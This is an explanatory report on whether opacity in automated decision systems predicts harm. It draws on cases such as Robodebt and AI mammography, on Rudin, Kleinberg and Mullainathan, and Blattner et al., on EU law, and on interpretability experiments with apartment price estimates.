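# Does opacity predict harm in deployed automated decision systems?

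## Opacity, harm and the assumption that links them

An automated decision system is software that makes, scores or recommends a decision about a person or a machine's action. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a very simple one, which averaged welfare recipients' income over time to work out whether they owed money. The BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* reported that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people, many of whom it pursued for debts that never existed. In Sweden, by contrast, a deep-learning system whose workings no radiologist could follow helped to read mammograms in a trial of 105,934 women. Screening with it caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the standard reading by two radiologists, with no more false alarms, according to *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*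 (*The Lancet*, 2026).

Law, policy and public debate often rest on the opposite assumption, that opaque systems are more dangerous than rules anyone can read. Two cases do not refute it, since a critic could easily pick two that support it. A fair test has to define "opaque" and "harm", because people use both words for several different things.

### From a fixed rule to a neural network

The simplest automated decision system is a fixed rule. A lender might refuse every applicant who earns less than $5,000 a year. A points score adds a little arithmetic: two points for a missed payment, one for less than a year in the present job, refusal at three. In a regression, the numbers come from data instead of from somebody's judgement. Logistic regression, a long-established form, computes

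p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

where p is the estimated probability that the applicant will default, each x is a fact about the applicant, and each b is a weight fitted to the records of past borrowers. With ten weights, a patient person can work out the result on a calculator and see what a higher income would have changed. A neural network strings together many sums of this kind. It passes the results of one layer through a non-linear function and on to the next layer, and it may hold anything from a few hundred weights to many billions. Each step is still simple arithmetic, but there is far too much of it to follow, and a single weight rarely stands for anything a person would recognise.

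A rule or formula is transparent if it is short enough for a person to read and work through by hand, even if its owner keeps it secret. Fixed rules, points scores and small regressions usually qualify. A regression on three hundred variables probably does not, so transparency is a matter of degree.

A readable system can also compute the wrong thing. Its target, the quantity it predicts or computes, may be a poor proxy for what matters, as the cost of care is for medical need. A points score and a neural network with the same bad target will both go wrong.

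### Opaque to whom, and why

Opacity is the inability of a given person to find out how a system reaches its outputs. The definition specifies a person because an engineer may fully understand a system that baffles the applicant it turns down. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), separated three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or agency withholds the workings to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code even when they have it. The third is the complexity of machine learning itself. Opacity from this third source is called technical opacity, and it remains even after full disclosure to an expert.

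Publication ends secrecy, and training or an expert who can translate helps with a lack of literacy. Neither does much about technical opacity. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a person who can understand each part of a model may still be unable to examine the whole, because it has too many connections and weights. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which is a matter of power, from "standard" opacity, which is a matter of processing method. These roughly match secrecy and technical opacity. It adds "deep" opacity, which concerns the information that data contain. New methods or additional data may later reveal information in a dataset that nobody could find before. This is mainly a worry about privacy, and it bears less on whether a particular decision was wrong.

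Each of Burrell's three sources of opacity can affect operators, the caseworkers, radiologists or drivers who work with a system and matter a great deal for safety because they could overrule it. A vendor may give a caseworker only a risk score. The vendor's engineers understand the score, but the caseworker can't tell whether it is sound or rests on a mistyped date of birth. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) reports from the research literature that explanations could help operators judge when to trust an output and when to step in. According to the same review, explanations of complex models are often inaccurate and can give a false impression that the system is robust or unbiased. An operator may therefore think they understand the system better than they do.

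Secrecy and technical opacity can each occur without the other. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, has published language models called OLMo with their weights, code and training data. The models are not secret, but no one reading those files could trace by hand why a model produced one sentence and not another.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) examines the reverse case, a simple model that stays hidden. Its models are decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules in which an applicant who meets every condition of any one rule is refused. Lenders have a commercial reason to hide such rules, because an outsider can submit many made-up applications, record the answers and train a copy. This attack is called model extraction, and every honest explanation of a refusal makes it easier.

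Zhong and colleagues therefore designed a method that gives true but narrow reasons. Suppose the lender's rule refuses everyone with an income under $5,000. A refused applicant aged 20 might be told that the reason was an income under $5,000 and an age of 20 or less. This explanation counts as faithful because it includes every condition of the rule that produced the refusal. Among faithful explanations up to a set length, the method looks for one that fits as few people in the lender's data as possible, so that an attacker learns little from it. Everyone who fits the stated reason would be refused, but the applicant could easily conclude that turning 21 would help, even though the rule doesn't consider age.

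In tests against three attack strategies, the method protected the underlying model effectively. The paper also describes how one kind of opacity can lead to another. Companies that cannot keep a readable model secret may go on using black boxes, with explanations that do not match how the model really decides, so a blanket demand for disclosure could push some firms towards technical opacity.

### What counts as harm

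To compare the harm two systems do, we need to know how often each hurts people, how badly, and for how long before somebody fixes the fault. If a system makes n decisions a month, a share r of them are harmful errors, each error causes an average loss of s, and the fault lasts d months, then total harm is n × r × s × d. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 decisions a month, with equal losses per error. One is opaque and errs in 2% of cases, and its owner finds the fault after 24 months. The other is transparent and errs in 4%, but its owner finds the fault after six. The opaque system makes half as many errors a month but harms twice as many people in total, 480 against 240. Real losses are harder to add up, because they can differ as much as a bankruptcy and a late payment.

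These numbers mean little unless they are compared with the results of whatever would realistically have made the decision otherwise, which is often a person. People do not have full access to the reasons for their own judgements either, and institutions are hard to see into. UNU, the United Nations University, concedes in an essay on governing AI that opacity "has always been a feature of governance" and that AI replaces one form of it with another, but it considers the exchange a bad one. A person can question a flawed human judgement, appeal against it and, with persistence, overturn it, whereas a biased algorithm that processes millions of decisions a day leaves ordinary appeal "largely illusory". This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it rests mostly on scale and weak appeal procedures, so a transparent rule that an agency applies to millions of people raises the same difficulty.

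Some writers count opacity as a harm in its own right. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for the British public sector, lists unexplainable outcomes among potential harms, alongside discrimination and unsafe results. One argument for this view is that someone who loses a benefit may be owed a reason as a matter of respect, even if the decision was correct. But if opacity is itself a harm, opaque systems are more harmful by definition. Testing whether opacity predicts harm therefore requires harms that can occur with or without it, such as a wrongful debt, a missed cancer or a crash.

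### Three claims

"Opaque systems are more dangerous" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The frequency claim is that opaque systems cause harm more often than transparent ones doing the same job. The best test would give both kinds of system the same cases, or assign cases to them at random, and count the harmful errors. More errors from the opaque system would support the claim, while an equal or lower number across several fields would be strong evidence against it. A raw tally of failures is much weaker evidence, because organisations tend to choose complex models for tasks such as reading images, where no transparent rule could do the job. These tasks are hard, so errors are likely with any kind of system.

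The severity claim is that opaque systems do more damage when they fail. Testing it requires comparing failures with similar reach and stakes, since a faulty rule that governs a national benefit will hurt more people than a faulty neural network in one clinic. The claim would hold if opaque systems still caused larger losses after that adjustment, perhaps because their errors are stranger and harder to contain. If the difference disappeared, scale would explain it better than opacity.

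The correction claim is that people find the failures of opaque systems later and remedy them less often. Testing it requires data such as the time from the first harm to its discovery, the time from discovery to a halt, and the share of victims who got redress. Longer delays for opaque systems than for comparable transparent ones would support the claim. Outcome validation, which means checking a system's outputs against what later happened in real cases, could make the claim false in practice. It doesn't require seeing how the system works, so an owner who does it well might find a fault in a neural network sooner than a careless agency finds one in a formula printed on its own forms.

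An explanation is also not enough to get a mistake corrected. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes the obstacles people faced when they tried to challenge automated decisions. Some American states never told people that a decision had been made or how to appeal. Going to court took money, time and knowledge of one's rights. The paper also cites a survey of 519 social media users, in which many of the 230 who appealed a moderation decision had trouble doing so, often because they had no instructions. Replacing the system with a two-line rule would not have removed any of these barriers, including secrecy about whether a decision had been made at all.

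The correction claim also makes the other two harder to test. If failures of opaque systems surface later, any count of known failures leaves out more of them, and a study could find that opaque systems fail no more often only because some of their failures have not yet been discovered. This problem mainly affects collections of news reports and lawsuits, rather than studies that follow up every case.

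### Where the assumption comes from

The idea that decision-makers behave better when they have to give reasons is much older than machine learning. In 1974 the United States Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in response to widespread discrimination in lending. The Act and its rules require a creditor who refuses credit to state the specific reasons. O'Shaughnessy finds two purposes behind this duty. One was to let consumers correct mistakes or improve their credit, which is a version of the correction claim. The other was to deter discrimination. A 1976 Senate report said that creditors who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. This is closer to the frequency claim, because the duty is supposed to prevent the harm. Whether the duty has worked is disputed. An officer of one creditor told researchers that it makes developers ask whether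 they would be comfortable disclosing publicly which variables they rely on, while other analysts find that consumers can rarely act on the notices they get.

Two books brought the worry to a wide public. *The Black Box Society* (2015), by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, is largely about secrecy, especially how freely finance and internet companies collect detailed information about people while hiding how they use it. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, uses the title phrase for models that combine opacity, scale and damage. The label works well for picking out systems that deserve attention, but it cannot show that opacity and damage go together, because it excludes opaque models that do no damage and readable models that do a lot.

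By 2019, the assumption was part of official policy. O'Shaughnessy cites a survey from that year in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability.

European law has restricted fully automated decisions since a 1995 directive. The directive's successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 25 May 2018 and gives stronger protection. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Lyons and colleagues note that when an exception applies, for instance because the person consented, they can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 applies however complex the system is, so it covers a fixed rule as well as a neural network.

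The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, rests more directly on opacity. The European Commission's *AI Act* page justifies the law partly by saying that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment in hiring or public benefits difficult to assess. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues similarly that people who get no insight into a decision cannot challenge it if it is wrong. Both passages make the correction claim, but neither offers evidence that opaque systems err more often.

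The Act's transparency duties start at different times, and an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 changed some of the dates. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. It requires providers, among other things, to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content, but these disclosures tell people little about how the system makes decisions. Providers of some content-generating systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

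The duties aimed at opacity in consequential decisions take effect later. They require providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations deploying them can understand how they work, which Recital 72 of the Act presents as an answer to "opacity and complexity". According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Nobody can yet measure the effects of these duties.

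Article 86 separately gives anyone seriously affected by such a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in it. The amendment postponed the main duties in the chapter on high-risk systems, but the European Commission's *Article 86* text places this right in a different chapter, Chapter IX. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much anyone can use it before December 2027.

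The Act also has a gap in its coverage of simple systems. It defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. An averaging formula like Robodebt's would most likely fall outside the definition.

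## Arguments and formal models for and against a link

A law that covers neural networks but not averaging formulas makes sense if complexity adds a danger of its own. The best-known argument that it does is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions because black boxes are often no more accurate and explanations added afterwards can be wrong.

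### Why a simple model often exists

Many important decisions use structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age, income or missed payments. Rudin reports that when such data are well prepared, neural networks often predict no better than a logistic regression or a short list of rules. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and won a prize, and black boxes had no advantage on the data. She also reports that COMPAS, a secret risk score used in American courts, predicts rearrest no better than a list of three rules.

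Rudin explains this pattern with the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. It contains every model that predicts almost as well as the best one:

R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε }

Here f* is the best available model and ε is the extra error we accept. If the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error rate of 21% or less.

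The set of models with similar accuracy is often large because data are finite. A model that gets 20% of 1,000 test cases wrong could have a true error rate anywhere between about 17.5% and 22.5%, so the test can't show which of many similar models is best. If these models also differ a lot from one another, some of them probably make nearly the same predictions as a short rule, which then belongs to the set too. An accurate, readable model therefore often exists, although finding it may take a lot of computing and expert time.

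Rudin presents this as an argument about what is likely, because she suspects that large Rashomon sets are common in practice. The argument also becomes somewhat weaker with more data. With a million test cases, the uncertainty around a 20% error rate is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a small advantage for the complex model is hard to dismiss as noise.

In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Zhang (2025) measured how much profit a retailer would lose by targeting customers with a rule that fits in a sentence. The data came from an American retailer that had mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 customers in 2003. Zhang trained a neural network to choose who should get the coupon, and also searched for the most profitable one-sentence rule. The best three-clause rule picked customers who had bought a lot at Christmas but had not spent much in spring, along with those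 who had spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. On customers held back from the training data, the network earned $3.03 per customer, the rule $2.80, and a coupon for everyone $2.42. The rule therefore earned 23 cents, or 7.5%, less per customer than the network, but did about as well as two other complex methods.

This mostly supports Rudin, but Zhang attributes the small gap to how little customers differed in their response to the coupon, and expects complex models to do better where people differ more or data are richer. In the same test, the network and the sentence each picked about 18% of customers, but only 6.3% of customers were on both lists. Two models with similar average performance can therefore select mostly different people. This hardly matters for a coupon, but for a loan, choosing the readable model from a Rashomon set also determines who is harmed by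 the mistakes.

### Explanations that misdescribe the model

If a readable model is not available, or the system's owner doesn't want to use one, the usual substitute is a post-hoc explanation, a simplified account of a black box written after it is built. Rudin points out that such an account must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box in every case, we could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of people misdescribes it for the other 10%, and the person reading it does not know which group they are in.

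An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produced them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model that uses race could reproduce many of its predictions and yield the explanation "this person is high-risk because he is black", although the original never used race. An explanation could also leave out a variable that the original does use. For images, a common method highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the result. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky in which the highlighted areas look essentially the same whether the method is explaining why the picture might show a husky or a flute.

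In Zhang's test, a three-clause rule learned directly from the data earned $2.80 per customer, while one built to imitate a neural network earned $2.59. This is a practical reason for a firm that needs a simple rule to learn it from the data instead of deriving it from a more complex model.

Some of Rudin's other objections to black boxes concern things that often accompany technical opacity. She notes that if staff enter more than 130 facts about each person and get 1% of them wrong, most forms will contain a mistake (about 73% of forms with 130 entries). But the length of the form causes these errors, so a published points score with 130 entries would have them too. Her point about outside information is more closely tied to opacity. A judge who can see how a score is calculated can tell that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge and allow for that, but a judge who sees only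 a number may not know what is missing or how much to adjust.

Rudin therefore suggests a possible mandate that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would make anyone who introduces a black box report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, because a regulator wouldn't have to prove that an equally accurate readable model exists.

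The argument is weakest for images and language. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels would be useless. Rudin describes a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The network bases its answer on these comparisons, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it came from. This is a real improvement, but no one could follow by hand how the network computes the similarity between two heads. Nobody has found a short rule that writes or translates text well, so Rudin's mandate would allow a black box for language and would change little for many of the newest systems.

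### What simplification can cost

Rudin argues that simpler models often lose little or no accuracy. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplicity can also reduce fairness, even when nobody intends to discriminate.

In the model, a college, employer or lender ranks applicants and accepts the top share. Each applicant has a list of features and belongs to either an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D. A true score measures how good each applicant is and depends only on the features, so two people with the same features have the same true score regardless of group. Group D is disadvantaged in that a smaller proportion of its members have the features that lead to high scores.

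The decision-maker simplifies by sorting applicants into cells by some features, ignoring the rest, and giving everyone in a cell the cell's average score. Short decision trees work this way. Efficiency is the average true score of the people accepted, and equity is the share of them from group D.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, under these conditions, for any simplification that lumps together people with different true scores, some more complex rule is at least as efficient and as equitable at every acceptance rate, and strictly better on both at one or more rates. They also proved that adding group membership to a simplified rule that ignores it makes the rule more efficient but less equitable. With the full, unsimplified score, the decision-maker has no such incentive to add group membership, because it provides no further information.

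Suppose a college has 100 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and D. In group A, 80 applicants are strong, with an expected score of 0.9, and 20 are weak, with an expected score of 0.3. In group D, the proportions are reversed. The college can identify strong applicants only by reading their essays, but it stops reading them to keep its rule simple. It can then no longer tell applicants within a group apart, and group membership becomes useful for predicting scores. The average expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 in A and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 in D. A college that cares only about scores would fill every place from group A and reject all 20 strong applicants from D.

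| How the college fills 100 places | Average score of those admitted | Expected number from group D |
|---|---|---|
| Draws lots, ignoring essays and group | 0.60 | 50 |
| Uses group but not essays | 0.78 | 0 |
| Uses essays but not group | 0.90 | 20 |
| Admits D's 20 strong applicants, then draws lots | 0.63 | 56 |

The theorem about efficiency and equity doesn't show that a typical complex model is fairer than a simple one. In the table, drawing lots is the simplest rule. By the theorem, some rule must improve on it in both efficiency and equity, and the rule in the last row does. But the college can achieve this only by using essays and group membership together, in group D's favour, and the law often forbids lenders and employers to use group membership at all. If the college read the essays but ignored group membership, the average score would rise a great deal, but the number of people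 admitted from group D would fall from 50 to 20.

The result about group membership has some support from real hiring. Several American cities and states have stopped employers from asking applicants about criminal records, a policy called "ban the box" meant to help people with convictions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a large field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr, who found that racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly after such policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see a record used race to guess at it. However, an incentive to use race doesn't always lead to its use. A bank that never learns its applicants' race can't use it directly, though it may be able to use postcode as a proxy.

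Kleinberg and Mullainathan say that other definitions of simplicity might lead to different results, and that simplifying is only one way to make a model interpretable. They also accept that a simple rule may be easier to audit for bias. Their theorems concern the harm a rule does while it works as designed, and their model doesn't include an auditor who could notice that harm and stop it.

### When a regulator should insist on simplicity

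*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models a lender that builds a credit score and a regulator that audits it. The lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap between racial groups or a score that still works in a recession. The regulator can follow only a few variables.

The regulator can restrict the lender to a simple formula using those few variables and so control the formula completely. Or it can allow a model of any complexity and set conditions on an explanation of the model, in this case a linear summary of how the score varies with those variables. The lender then complies on everything the summary covers and does as it likes with the rest.

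If L(x) is the score the lender would choose, R(x) the score the regulator would choose, and s(x) the few variables the regulator can follow, the complex model is better for the regulator when

min_β E[(L(x) − R(x) − β·s(x))²] < min_β E[(R(x) − β·s(x))²]

The left side measures how much of their disagreement the explanation misses, and the right side measures how badly a simple formula reproduces the regulator's ideal score. A simplicity requirement is therefore optimal only when the disagreement is harder to summarise than the ideal score.

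In a simple example, a regulator can check only how a credit score treats past defaults, and it disagrees with the lender about just one other variable, a credit line secured on the applicant's home. The lender wants to award 20 points for it. A simple formula leaves the variable out, so it awards zero points. With a complex model, the lender can award all 20 because the explanation given to the regulator doesn't cover the credit line. The complex model is better for the regulator if its ideal is 15 points, since 20 is closer to that than zero is, but the simple formula is better if its ideal is 5. If the regulator can instead ask for an explanation that covers the credit line, the disagreement disappears. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explanation, as opposed to a general one, which covers the variables that best summarise the whole score.

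Simplicity does damage and brings no benefit when a vendor and a hospital agree on how likely each kind of patient is to have a disease but serve different mixes of patients. A flexible model can fit each kind of patient separately, so the difference in mix causes no conflict. A simple model has to compromise between them, and the best compromise for the vendor's patients may be a poor one for the hospital's.

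Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 American credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained a complex model on 518 variables to predict default within two years, then simulated different rules for the lender. With no constraint, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve applicants who did not belong to an ethnic or racial minority than those who did. With a general explanation, the gap fell to 0.9 points, and with a targeted one it fell close to zero while the score remained a good predictor. Forcing the lender to use a very simple model reduced the gap by 1.0 point, to about 3.5, and made predictions considerably worse. A second test, with a regulator concerned about recessions, also favoured complex models over simple ones.

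This is the most direct evidence in this literature against a blanket rule requiring simple models, because both the lender and the regulator did better with a black box. However, it is a simulation, so no real lender tried to get round the rules, and the researchers had to estimate people's race from names and addresses. The main sample covered only people who had obtained a card, although the researchers added 50,000 files of rejected applicants for the test on risk.

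Rudin's worry about false explanations only partly applies, because the regulator in the model sees a summary that is incomplete but true. If a lender could tamper with the summary, the case for simple formulas would be stronger. Blattner and colleagues note that regulators could judge lenders by results once loans fall due. This would reduce the need to limit complexity, but the results arrive late, and it is hard to tell from them whether a lender had a bad scoring model or bad luck.

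### Secrecy that serves the decision-maker

The regulator in that model gets a truthful summary, but in practice a system's owner often decides what outsiders may see. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examined this deliberate secrecy in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ from its own. They treat the public as the principal and agencies, lenders and employers as its imperfect agents. An agent that has cut corners or built in a bias has a strong reason to keep the system hidden.

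Secrecy could predict harm without causing it if owners with something to hide choose it more often. Secret systems would fail more often on average, even if publishing their details would not have prevented any mistakes. Secrecy would also delay the discovery of mistakes, as the correction claim predicts. Neither effect depends on a system's complexity, so both apply as much to a hidden points score as to a hidden neural network.

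Owners usually defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a published system or by claiming trade secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg reply to the first argument that serious gaming is possible only when the system uses a loose proxy for what it is meant to measure, people can easily change that proxy, and the change doesn't make them more deserving. Nobody can lower their age to get a better score, and an applicant who pays off debts because the formula rewards it has become a safer borrower. The main justification for trade secrecy is that it lets innovators recover their costs. This is a weak reason when a government builds its own system or pays a contractor to design one, because the public has already paid for the work. It is stronger for a company selling a standard product, which does face the risk of copying that Zhong and colleagues describe.

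Cofone and Strandburg suggest that disclosure start with the pattern of errors, which reveals neither the formula nor a way to cheat it. A lender loses money when it approves someone who defaults, but may barely notice when it refuses someone who would have repaid. If wrongful refusals far outnumber wrongful approvals, or fall mostly on one group, the lender may have designed the system for its own benefit. Cofone and Strandburg would then presume that the lender must disclose more, unless it can justify the pattern.

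This is a form of outcome validation, so it also works for technically opaque systems. But it requires knowing which decisions were wrong. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so wrongful refusals, the errors that matter most to applicants, are the hardest to count. An agency could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, or investigate some cases by hand, but both cost money.

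### Prices and competition

A system that makes no mistakes can also harm people when that serves its owner's interests. A shop with a black box that predicts exactly how much each customer would pay could use it either to win customers with discounts or to charge each one as much as possible. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang argued that competition largely determines which happens. Accurate targeting helps competing firms offer better deals, but a monopolist can use the same model to take as much as it can from each buyer. The lack of transparency can then become harmful, especially if the model uses protected characteristics such as race.

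Zhang's coupon study does not test this, because it covers a single retailer and measures only profit. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) provides some support. It compares personal prices with a single price for everyone in a general model of competing firms. Personal prices help consumers and hurt firms when most potential customers already buy from someone, which tends to happen when there are many firms or production costs are low. When many potential customers buy from no one, personal prices hurt consumers and help firms. If only some firms have the data to set personal prices, consumers can be worse off than if all firms did or none did. These results are about personalisation rather than opacity, and a published formula with enough variables could personalise prices too. They suggest that the same opaque pricing system could help customers in one market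 and hurt them in another.

Explanations can also affect competition. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two competing firms whose customers care equally about price but differ in their preferences for quality and explanations. In the model, a duty to explain often makes society better off, but requiring full explanations can leave both firms and consumers worse off, partly because firms lose a way to differ from each other and to serve customers with different tastes. The model treats an explanation only as a product feature that customers enjoy. Explanations never reveal mistakes in it, so it leaves out the benefit that matters most for the correction claim.

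### The comparison with people and medicines

All these arguments compare one kind of model with another and leave out human decision-makers. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that critics overestimate how transparent people are and so hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. A judge's stated reasons for a sentence, for example, may omit hunches the judge is unaware of. Zerilli and colleagues argue that since we accept such reasons from people, we should accept the same kind of explanation from machines and not demand an account of their inner workings.

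Psychologists have found evidence that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes experiments in which Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues asked people how well they understood the way a human expert or an algorithm would assess a defendant, check an MRI scan for disease or judge a job interview. Participants believed they understood the human better. When the researchers first asked them to explain how the decision would be made, their confidence fell for both, but it fell further for the human, and in some cases the difference vanished. The experiments show that people misjudge their own understanding, but not that human and machine decisions are equally open to correction.

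Defenders of opaque systems in medicine make a similar comparison with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Trials showing that the treatments helped were enough to justify using them. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, until trials proved the theory wrong. On this view, patients should care whether someone has carefully tested a system, and choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand could lead to deaths.

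The comparison with aspirin supports testing outcomes more than it supports accepting opaque systems. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, but a neural network can become less accurate when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, so a trial at one hospital may reveal little about how well the network would work at another. Accurate outputs also don't always make patients healthier. If doctors misread or ignore a black box's outputs, a slightly less accurate system that they understand might do more good. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

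Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. An automated system pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. An explanation of the kind Zerilli and colleagues recommend would be that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it. This is useless for preventing another crash because it leaves out the design fault, heavy reliance on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that an algorithm, even one that works properly, can always be explained in terms of beliefs and reasons.

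Zerilli and colleagues could answer that we don't ask for a diagram of a judge's brain either. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that we would ask for a neurological explanation if we could get one. When a neurological disorder makes someone shout insults, we explain it by the disorder and not by the person's intentions, but no such account exists for most human decisions. Engineers can often inspect and change an algorithm's design, so they bear more responsibility for what it does. People also have a right to privacy that machines lack, and people who state their reasons often try to live up to them afterwards, whereas a program that generates explanations does not.

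The aircraft example is better evidence for letting investigators see a system's design than for avoiding complex models. An engineer could describe the fault in a sentence, and a neural network's owner can also disclose which sensors the network relies on. Günther and Kasirzadeh present the stricter standard as a default that other considerations might override, for instance if the standard prevented the use of a powerful but opaque system where it could lead to a breakthrough.

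## Experiments on whether people catch more errors when they can see the model

A judge might plausibly adjust a risk score because she can see what it leaves out, as Rudin suggests, but we need experiments to test whether people do this. Researchers can give two groups the same predictions, show only one group how the model works, and measure how far each group departs from a bad prediction. This isolates the effect of seeing the model better than comparing real systems, which also differ in accuracy and purpose.

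### Estimating apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments of this kind with 3,800 people recruited online, and published their hypotheses in advance. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, they describe how participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some got a model with two variables and some got one with eight, and in each case half saw the formula while the other half saw only its output. A fifth group had no model. The two-variable formula was

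price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The longer formula kept these numbers and added six more variables, such as the maintenance fee. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost all of the apartments.

After ten practice rounds, participants judged twelve new apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The first ten apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One of these was an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula values it at $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. Anyone who reads the formula can see that the extra bathrooms cause this mistake.

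People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the hidden eight-variable model. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because its predictions were more accurate on average. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated prediction than people who didn't.

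For the other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's prediction. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, people who saw a formula made worse estimates of the actual price. People with no model did better on this apartment than people who had one.

### Why a visible formula can hide a mistake

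Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues first checked whether New York's high prices had confused people. They divided the prices by ten, recruited 750 new participants and got much the same results.

The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, changed the order of the task. People estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw its predictions next to their own first estimates and could revise them. This time, those who saw a formula corrected the inflated predictions about as well as those who didn't. Detection had improved in the groups with a visible formula, but they still had no advantage. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model:

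weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,500,000 and settles on $1,150,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the short visible formula as for the long hidden one.

There are two likely reasons why showing people the formula did harm in the earlier experiments. The numbers on the screen may have distracted them from the apartment's odd layout. They may also have stuck to the number they had just written down as their guess of the model's prediction. People who understood the formula guessed, correctly, that the model would predict a high price, and this may have raised their own estimates. Those who couldn't see the formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower.

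The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, removed the guessing step and used only the two-variable model. Half the participants saw a warning in red when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got no warning, people who could see the formula still stayed closer to the inflated predictions, so the guessing step cannot fully explain the effect. People who got the warning corrected the model more, and the difference between those who could see the formula and those who couldn't was no longer significant. A warning like this could also work for a black box, because it depends on the facts of the case and not on how the model works. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, and a deployed system would have to detect such cases.

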